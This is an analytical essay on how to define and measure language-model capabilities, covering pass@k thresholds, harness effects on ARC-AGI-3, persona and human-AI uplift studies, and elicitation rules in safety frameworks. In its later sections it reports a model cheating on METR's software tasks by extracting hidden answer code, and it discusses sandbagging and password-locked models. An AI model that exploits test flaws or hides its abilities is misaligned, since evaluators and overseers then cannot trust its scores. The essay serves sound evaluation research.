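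The lower threshold comes from the case of no successes in 128 attempts. Zero successes don't prove that p is zero. With 95% confidence, they rule out only those values of p that would produce k failures in a row less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ᵏ < 0.05, so p > 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is about 3/k.

This upper bound on p is 2.3% for 128 attempts and about 0.3% for 1,000. A model that succeeds on 0.2% of attempts would still fail 1,000 times in a row about 14% of the time. Such failures become likely across many problems. If a base model has a 0.3% chance on each of 100 problems and gets 1,000 attempts at each, it will fail every attempt on about five of them. A trained model that solved those five would seem to have acquired new abilities.

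Wang and colleagues argue that new abilities can come from improving old ones. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% raises the overall rate to 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which moves it from below the lower threshold to above the upper one.

To test this, they invented four systems of symbolic calculation, including one based on knitting instructions and another on a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became feasible after training, with an average success rate of about 60%. The other 77.4% did not reach the upper threshold. Success on whole problems correlated strongly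 with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

Training on single operations can't have taught the models the longer solutions, so this is good evidence that improving individual operations can make new combinations of them reliable. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) reports a similar result in ordinary mathematics, where GRPO reduced elementary errors but didn't improve planning. Wang and colleagues also found that the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had previously done well.

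But the lower threshold is too high to mark an inability. The five-step problem, with p = 0.24%, falls far below it, yet the base model would solve the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. Yue and colleagues could therefore say that the model was already able to solve it before reinforcement learning.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the token choices that matter within an answer. They had a base model write answers to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of training's improvement in single-attempt performance. With 256 attempts, the combined models solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

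The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent amounts to roughly 250 hints per answer from a better model. A simpler intervention is stronger evidence of an existing ability. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", a word with no mathematical content, raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training.

### What probability "can" requires

Because even random tokens would succeed at a large enough k, Yue and colleagues rely on values that they consider practical, such as 128 or 1,024. This is also a threshold, much lower than the 12.5% that Wang and colleagues require. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 0.2% to 60%:

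| What "can" requires | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Any chance above zero | Can | Can |
| An even chance of one success in 1,000 attempts (p of about 0.07%) | Can | Can |
| At least 12.5% per attempt | Cannot | Can |
| At least 90% per attempt | Cannot | Cannot |

Only the third standard implies that training gave the model a new capability, although the measured probabilities are the same under every standard. Meeting a threshold also doesn't rule out luck. Blind guessing on a four-option question succeeds 25% of the time, so a guesser counts as able to answer it under the 12.5% standard.

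In this example, training reduces the average number of attempts per success from 500 to fewer than two. This reduction matters most to users who can't check answers automatically.

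## Comparisons of weights, personas, tool-using systems and human-AI teams

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it is natural to say that the model itself became more reliable. Scores also rise when the weights stay the same but someone adds a better memory, a different role or a skilled user. It is then unclear whether the capability belongs to the weights, the persona that a user talks to, the system of model and scaffold, or the team of person and model.

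### The weights

Harding and Sharadin attribute capabilities to the weights and architecture. They argue that this fits how people talk, since hardly anyone makes claims about what GPT-4 can do on particular chips. It also fits how evaluators work. They change the sampling method and still say they are testing the same model, and they sometimes read the probabilities of the candidate tokens instead of the generated text.

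The best evidence for this choice comes from changing only the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to find out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, connects models to the games through a scaffold it calls a "harness". In its standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls this the like-for-like comparison. If the harness was the same, the 55-point difference presumably comes from the models.

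Outsiders can't confirm this, because OpenAI doesn't let them examine either model's weights. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, concedes that a model could be using tools behind the developer's interface, where testers can't see them. Testing such a model means testing the weights together with whatever the developer has connected to them.

The main difficulty is that the weights do little on their own. For example, they can't play a game of several hundred moves unless a program keeps feeding them the new screen and a record of earlier screens. Saying that the weights can play the game means that they would play it in suitable surroundings.

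Harding and Sharadin count whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model. They also hold that especially complex scaffolding amounts to a change in the architecture and so creates a new model, though they don't say how complex it has to be. As with fine-tuning, the new model's success would then be only indirect evidence about the old model, even though scaffolding leaves the weights unchanged.

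### Personas and conversations

Most users think they are talking to an assistant, not a mathematical function. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that a chatbot's outputs are a kind of role play. On this view, people can describe what the character knows or wants in everyday terms without claiming that the model playing it has a human mind.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, a label that leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates Chalmers considers for the conversational partner: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model, and a "thread". Chalmers chooses the thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. The model seems a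 poor candidate because thousands of people may be talking to it at once, and the hardware seems a poor one because different machines may produce successive replies. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which shoppers think of as one cart even though several machines around the world implement it.

Chalmers's question is about conversational partners, but his answer also fits some capabilities. Suppose a user takes an hour to teach a chatbot a card game she invented. A new conversation with the same weights starts without the rules, so it seems natural to say that the first thread can play the game and the second can't.

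However, if the user copies the whole first conversation into a new one, the new thread can play too. The skill seems to consist of a general ability in the weights to follow written rules and a text that contains them. The text is then closer to an opportunity to use that ability than to a separate capability.

A persona is narrower than a thread, since a user can ask for several characters in one conversation. Experiments with assigned roles give little reason to think that a persona adds capabilities. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested four families of models on 2,410 factual questions, using prompts with 162 different roles. On the whole, the models did no better with a role than without one. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight raised accuracy, but methods for predicting that role often did no better than picking one at random. With 162 roles, at least one will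 often produce the right answer by luck, much as one of many repeated samples would.

Assigning a model a persona can lower its scores considerably. Shashank Gupta and colleagues (2023) had models answer reasoning questions as members of various social groups, and the models did worse on some tests under most of these personas. Sometimes a model declined to answer a mathematics question, citing a stereotype about the group. Such a refusal doesn't show that the model can't do the mathematics.

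A persona's fictional abilities should also be distinguished from real ones. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with chatbots as make-believe. If a prompt describes a character as the world's best codebreaker, the character can break every code in the story but perhaps none outside it. But if the character writes a program that runs, the program also works outside the story, so something real must have been able to write it. For most capability claims, it therefore seems better to treat the persona as a background condition that affects how well the model performs.

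### One model with two scores

The same weights can get very different scores in different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

In the standard harness, the model decides which notes to keep from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it uses "compaction", which replaces a long conversation with a summary. These are Astra's scores at different settings for how much it reasons:

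| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different settings. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. ARC Prize bases its scores on a single run, so differences of a point or two within the right-hand column may be due to chance.

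OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

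Astra's scores suggest that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, but the Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 61 points. A better record of the conversation itself probably helps too.

It is easy to misread 62.7% as the share of games that Astra can solve. ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, its score for that level is

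min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as people do on a level gets 25% for it, and one that never finishes the level gets nothing. Later levels count for more, and no game can contribute more than 100%. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on levels that carry 62.7% of the weight and never finishing the others. To score 99.9%, Astra must have finished all 55 games, because failing to finish the last level of even one would have lowered its score by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

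The 62.7% score measures how well Astra plays when it has to preserve what it learns in its own notes, under the same conditions as every other developer's model. ARC Prize thinks a future AI with fully general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. The 99.9% score measures how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI built for it, and OpenAI says it trains and deploys its models with such features. TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system", while OpenAI sells a model. But Astra in the standard harness is also an assembled system, though a simpler one, so the 62.7% isn't a score for the weights alone either.

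### What a harness contributes

The best argument for ascribing capabilities to the whole system is that only the whole system ever plays a game. But part of the performance people credit to the model may come from the harness.

In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model writes a program that describes how the game works. The harness checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a plan and stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails. Three models, one of them tested at two effort settings, scored between 1.2% and 20.2% on the 25 public games with the basic harness, and between 86.1% and 99.2% with Schema. Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use what they know.

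Part of the improvement comes from things the harness does for the model. On the ten hardest games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full harness and 59.2% without the planning tools. In one level without them, its program correctly reproduced all 252 recorded transitions, but the model worked out the route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system. So the model understood that level's rules, and the search made its play efficient. The result supports Zeng and colleagues if the claim is that the model can understand the game, but any claim that it can play as efficiently as a person has to count the search as part of the reason.

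Schema also raises a problem for Harding and Sharadin's remark about complex scaffolding. If Schema is complex enough to make a new model, its success doesn't show what Opus 4.8 could do. If Schema is only a background condition, Opus 4.8 could play the games all along, at least on the orthodox reading.

A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the test, so success with it on one game may not extend to another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also reports that a handcrafted harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but that the model scored 0.0% on another game with and without the harness.

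Zeng and colleagues partly answer this worry by testing Schema on 21 public text games from DiG-bench, where players also have to discover the rules. At medium effort, Astra won 11 games with the basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. So Schema's benefits aren't confined to ARC-AGI-3, although it helped less when the model reasoned more.

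A capability that at first belongs only to a system of model and harness may also end up in the model's weights. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that prompting for step-by-step reasoning began as a technique researchers applied from outside the model. OpenAI later developed the idea internally and sold the result as a model, o1.

### People working with models

"The model can do X" and "a person can do X with the model" are different claims, and neither implies the other. A person can bake a cake with a recipe from a chatbot that can't bake. A model may be able to find the flaw in a contract when a lawyer asks the right question, while a user who doesn't know what to ask never gets that answer. Harding and Sharadin's account covers only claims about what the model can do.

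Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested a claim of the second kind. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), and five without them (6.6%).

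The result is too imprecise to show that models don't help. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the control group's actual rate they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% versus 55%), though this difference could also be due to chance. A later analysis estimated a typical improvement of 1.4 times across all the tasks, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

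The trial also shows why a team may fail where a model scores well on tests. Expert-written test questions contain the right technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Two in five participants with access to models never gave them a picture to analyse. Using the models more didn't predict success in growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also contributed to the problem, as they often gave wrong answers to questions about genetic sequences.

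Results differ for work that people can do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models made novices 4.16 times more accurate. This figure seems to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. On most of the tests, novices with models did much better than those without, and they often approached or exceeded the scores of the models alone. On one test with long answers, the two groups of novices did about equally well. The results may differ from those of the laboratory trial partly because a novice working on a computer can hand most of the task to the model, whereas in a laboratory she still has to do the physical work.

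A human-AI team doesn't always have the capabilities of its better member. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Teams tended to outperform their better member when that was the person, and to do worse than it when it was the AI.

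For example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a person 70%. If she overrules the model on a random fifth of the cases, the team is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70%, or 86% of the time. That is much better than she would do alone, but worse than the model alone. The team would beat the model only if she could tell when the model was likely to be wrong.

"A person can do X with the model" can also be true if the model contributed nothing. It is true of the four novices who completed the core tasks with models, but they might have succeeded without them. The trial included a control group to measure what difference the models made.

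### Keys, locks and shared capabilities

We can avoid choosing among the four candidates by accepting that a thing's capabilities can depend on its surroundings. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that perfect duplicates can differ in them. For example, a key has the power to open a certain door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses that power even though the key itself hasn't changed. An exact copy made after the change would never have the power.

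Lewis holds that duplicates share their dispositions, so he would presumably say that the key's own disposition is to open locks of a certain shape, and that changing the lock doesn't affect it. Both descriptions can be useful. Someone choosing a key for this door cares whether the key opens it, while a locksmith with a drawer full of keys cares what shape of lock each key opens.

If extrinsic capabilities are allowed, two identical copies of Astra's weights can have different capabilities because one runs with the Provider Adapter and the other with the standard harness. The whole system can also be capable of playing the games, as can a thread that has already learned the rules of one of them. A person may be able to finish a game with Astra's help. These claims are compatible, just as we can say both that a key opens a door and that the person turning it does.

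But if all four can have capabilities at once, a list of capabilities could count a single success several times, as if the weights, the thread, the system and the team had each achieved something. Extrinsic capabilities also aren't copied along with the weights, so they are a poor guide to what a released copy could do.

The more serious problem is that a system can gain extrinsic capabilities very easily. Suppose an engineer connects UNIFORM, the model that picks every token at random, to a program that replaces its output with the correct sum. UNIFORM would then have the extrinsic capability to add. A pencil would likewise have the extrinsic capability to prove theorems when a mathematician uses it to write proofs.

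A tester can limit this by replacing one part of a system, leaving the rest unchanged and measuring how much the success rate falls. The key's shape matters, for example, because a differently cut key wouldn't open the same lock. If she replaced UNIFORM with any other model, the sums would still be right, so UNIFORM contributes nothing. Sol's and Astra's scores differed by 55 points in ARC Prize's standard harness, so the model clearly matters there. When ARC Prize kept Astra but changed the harness, the scores differed by about 36 points at the same effort, so the harness matters too. Hong and colleagues' trial was the same kind of test, and removing the models made no clear difference to the main outcome.

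The two differences for Astra can't be turned into shares of the credit, because the parts depend on each other. The size of a difference also depends on the replacement. In Schema, replacing either Claude Fable 5 or the weaker Opus 4.8 with UNIFORM would bring the score close to zero, while replacing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 lowers it only from 99.2% to 86.1%. Taken alone, the smaller drop might suggest that the harness accounts for nearly all of the score.

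## What developers and evaluators mean when they report a capability

Developers rarely state which sense of "can" they mean when they report a capability, but their testing rules often imply one. For example, if the rules require evaluators to remove refusals, the result is probably not meant to describe what ordinary customers will see.

These rules matter most for safety frameworks, which are developers' policies on which dangerous capabilities would require extra precautions. If a framework requires precautions once a model "can" do something, a stricter reading of "can" delays those precautions.

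### What testers must try before they report a failure

METR (2024) published unusually detailed elicitation guidelines for measuring the capabilities that someone could probably reach with a plausible amount of further work on a model, such as fine-tuning, better prompts or better tools. The resulting score doesn't measure the model's typical performance or its best performance as it stands. METR chose this target because someone may steal the weights and fine-tune them, and because users of a widely available model will try many approaches. A developer might also have adjusted a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping the underlying abilities.

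The evaluator begins with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, adds the best available scaffold, and chooses the version that performs best. She then studies the model's failures on practice tasks before running the final test. METR sorts the failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Refusals belong here, as do bugs that cut off the instructions. The evaluator corrects them even in the final test.
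- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons badly about a difficult technical concept. She tries to remove them during practice but lets them stand in the final test.
- **Tradeoffs** are easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example, while one that never checks makes more mistakes. She can correct these in the final test too, or make a reasonable attempt during practice and then let them stand.

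To correct a spurious failure, the evaluator may repeat the run, repair it at the point of failure, or count it as a success. The choice can change the score considerably. The homework model described earlier scores 57% if its 80 refusals and evasions count as failures, but 97% if they count as successes. Counting them as successes assumes that the model would have got all 80 sums right, which is what the test is meant to measure. Repeating the run without the refusal avoids that assumption.

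METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month, and accepts that the result may still be too low or too high. The guidelines are reasoned guesses, and METR had not yet tried them in a full evaluation.

An independent checklist, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, makes similar recommendations. It recommends many attempts per task where the threat allows them, and treats further training on similar tasks as a bonus. It also calls for giving outside evaluators at least a "helpful-only" model (one without refusal training) and letting them test it without filters.

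The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by what people with specified skills or resources could do with a model. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. Another covers models that a well-resourced team, for instance one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, could use in place of a world-leading specialist. These thresholds come closest to the best-case reading, with the search limited by an adversary's resources.

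The policy covers fine-tuning, because it recommends that developers of the more dangerous models show that even capable thieves who modify the weights would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two teams could therefore apply the same threshold after very different amounts of elicitation.

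The policy's threshold for automated research also includes a cost limit. One way for a model to meet the threshold is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the competitive cost.

Testers don't always do what their own rules require. Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) includes a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting for step-by-step reasoning or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the tests were unlikely to have missed much.

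The *Preparedness Framework* plays the same role at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and combines cheap, frequent tests with rarer, more rigorous ones. This approach also fits the best-case reading.

OpenAI's thresholds need not involve a skilled user, however. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, so it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing another version of the framework.

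### Working definitions in research papers

Researchers who want to improve models have less reason to imagine an adversary, and their definitions are often closer to typical performance. Balasubramanian and colleagues say that a capability is present in a model M if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

where m is the score on question q with prompt p, E is the average over stated distributions of questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline. The average must be significantly above the baseline and must survive small changes of wording. By this definition, a capability that appears only with a password is not present, though it would still count as latent in their terms. They thus need something like the best-case reading as well as the average.

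*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* looks for a stable pattern over groups of test items that are alike in the information supplied, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required form of answer. This guards against reading too much into one failure or one benchmark average. But a stable pattern of failure can still have a trivial cause. In one of the paper's cases, further training cut a model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, almost in half, to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. The engineers had accidentally left out the part of the training signal that teaches a model to stop. When they restored it, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the further training. An evaluator who saw only the low score could have reported a loss of reasoning ability.

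*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* defines a capability as success when testers supply the correct earlier steps, which removes a different obstacle. On tasks the paper classes as cognitive, supplying those steps raised the average success rate of 12 models from 0.41 to 0.72. A customer who has to rely on the model for every step should expect something like the lower figure. The higher figure is more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix, but part of the increase may come from seeing the problem broken into steps, since supplying *wrong* answers to the earlier steps also improved the scores of ten of the 12 models on these tasks.

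### Three time horizons for one model

Even after evaluators have settled on the prompts and tools, they may disagree about what counts as doing the task. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

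METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon, measured in human working time, in three ways:

| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

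How evaluators treat cheating can have a large effect on the result. Suppose a model makes 20 runs at long tasks. It honestly solves four, honestly fails four and cheats successfully on 12. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The same model can therefore be below, at or above the 50% line.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which treats following the rules as part of the task. But a model that cheats then gets a zero even if it could have solved the problem honestly, so the score mixes capability with a propensity to take shortcuts. The 11.3-hour figure may therefore underestimate what the model could do if it kept to the rules.

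Discarding the runs assumes that cheating gives no information about the model's ability to do the task. Harding and Sharadin's account supports this, at least when the cheating shows that the model wasn't trying to do the task itself. But the remaining runs are a fair sample only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty, and a model may cheat most when it is stuck. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce. Only five of the 228 in the set are for 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. As a result, the upper end of the confidence interval is almost 900 times the lower end. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, where the upper end is less than five times the lower.

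Counting cheating as success assumes that the task is to get the scoring program to report a success by any means. That assumption is wrong for a claim about software engineering, because copying a hidden answer is not the same as writing the program. The cheating runs mimic the capability to write software, but they are a manifestation of a different capability, which is finding and exploiting flaws in the system that tests the model. Someone worried about computer security would want to know that the model can do this.

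Repairing the flaws and repeating the runs would be better, as METR's guidelines recommend for spurious failures. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Both changes would show what the model does when it has no shortcut or is less likely to take one.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

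### Which reading suits which decision

A company buying a coding assistant needs to know how well the assistant typically performs with the prompts its own staff will write. The company should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes the tests without working is useless. If nobody will check the results, the company should also ask for the success rate on single attempts.

The relevant figure for a decision about misuse is the best performance that the likely adversaries could feasibly reach. Typical performance is a poor guide because misusers aren't typical users. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that whether a test can set a limit on the risk depends on whether the testers are more capable than those adversaries. A hundred full-time contractors may well be more competent than the lone terrorists they stand in for, but not more competent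 than the whole open-source community.

The number of people searching can matter as much as their skill. Suppose finding an unusual but effective prompt takes 100,000 hours of searching on average. A hundred contractors who work 40 hours a week for four weeks put in 16,000 hours and have about a 15% chance of finding it. A million users who each spend an hour searching will almost certainly find it.

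When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can train it further, so a report on what the model could learn to do at low cost may be more useful than one on what it can already do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* points out that many more people can afford to enhance a model than to train a large one. A developer could report, for example, that a model stayed below some score through 300 million tokens of training on the relevant material, the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models.

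Developers have an incentive to use best-case and typical performance the wrong way round. A best-case figure makes an advertisement look better, while a typical figure makes a dangerous capability look less worrying. Developers should choose the figure that suits the decision it will inform, and one who reports a best-case score for programming should not switch to typical performance for weapons.

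### Elicitation budgets and negative findings

The widest reading of "can" seems to make nearly every model capable of everything, because it puts no limit on elicitation. A stated budget supplies a limit. Let s\*(b) be the highest success rate that anyone could reach on a set of tasks by spending budget b on elicitation. A larger budget can only keep s\*(b) the same or raise it. The claim that a model can do the tasks then means that

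s\*(b) ≥ r,

where r is the success rate that counts as reliable. Someone can refute this without having to consider every possible prompt or unlimited training.

The budget must list labour, computing, training examples and attempts separately, because they aren't interchangeable. In Taylor and colleagues' audit, training on a single correct example revealed more about a locked model than 160 hours of work without training. The claim also needs a rule against supplying the capability from outside, since a few lines of code that do the arithmetic would fit within almost any budget.

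Fixing a budget doesn't make negative findings final either. A team that fails with budget b knows only the best result of its own search, and s\*(b) may be higher because a more skilled team could have used the same budget better. A critic could conclude that no evaluator is entitled to report that a model cannot do something.

The evaluator can at least measure how often her procedure misses a capability. METR suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model, and later having another team try to improve on the result. Suppose she starts with a 20% probability that a model has a dangerous capability. If her procedure finds such capabilities 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the probability to about 2.4%. If it finds them only half the time, the probability is still about 11%. These figures assume that the procedure never finds a capability that isn't there, and that natural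 capabilities are as easy to find as password-locked ones, which may not be true.

She can also leave a margin for what her search missed and for what later techniques may add. METR recommends one, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed deployment without stronger safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It is hard to know how wide the margin should be. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", but Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

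A negative finding can still justify a decision that can be reversed later. Redwood Research argues that while the weights stay secure on a developer's servers, the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so releasing them calls for a wider safety margin.

Developers already act before they know for certain whether a model has a capability. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on that judgement alone. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" a capability had a similar effect. A framework can require precautions until the developer has good evidence that a capability is missing,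 so a developer whose search is too weak to provide that evidence must keep the precautions in place.

### A form for capability claims

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list what a reader needs in order to interpret an evaluation. The list includes the identity of the system, its settings and tools, the task and the measure of success. A form for capability claims could be shorter, provided that it gives the effort spent on elicitation a line of its own. Filled in for METR's figure of 11.3 hours, it would look like this:

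| Entry | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| System | GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's scaffold. OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one; METR does not state which produced the figure |
| Background conditions | Access through OpenAI's interface; a "ReAct" scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools; token limit not stated |
| Elicitation budget | Not stated |
| Task range | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set of software tasks, few of them longer than 16 hours |
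| Success rate | 50% on tasks that take people 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40), with cheating counted as failure |

Stated in this form, the claim is narrower than a headline about an "11-hour AI" would suggest, and its gaps are easier to see. It doesn't include an elicitation budget, so a safety official can't tell whether another month of elicitation work would have raised the figure slightly or doubled it. A buyer would want a success rate much higher than 50%, on tasks like her own.

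For a negative claim, the evaluator would record the highest success rate she found and the date of the search. Instead of "the model cannot do X", she would write, for example, "four people tried for a month to get the model to do X, using 500 training examples, and the best version succeeded on 3% of the tasks".
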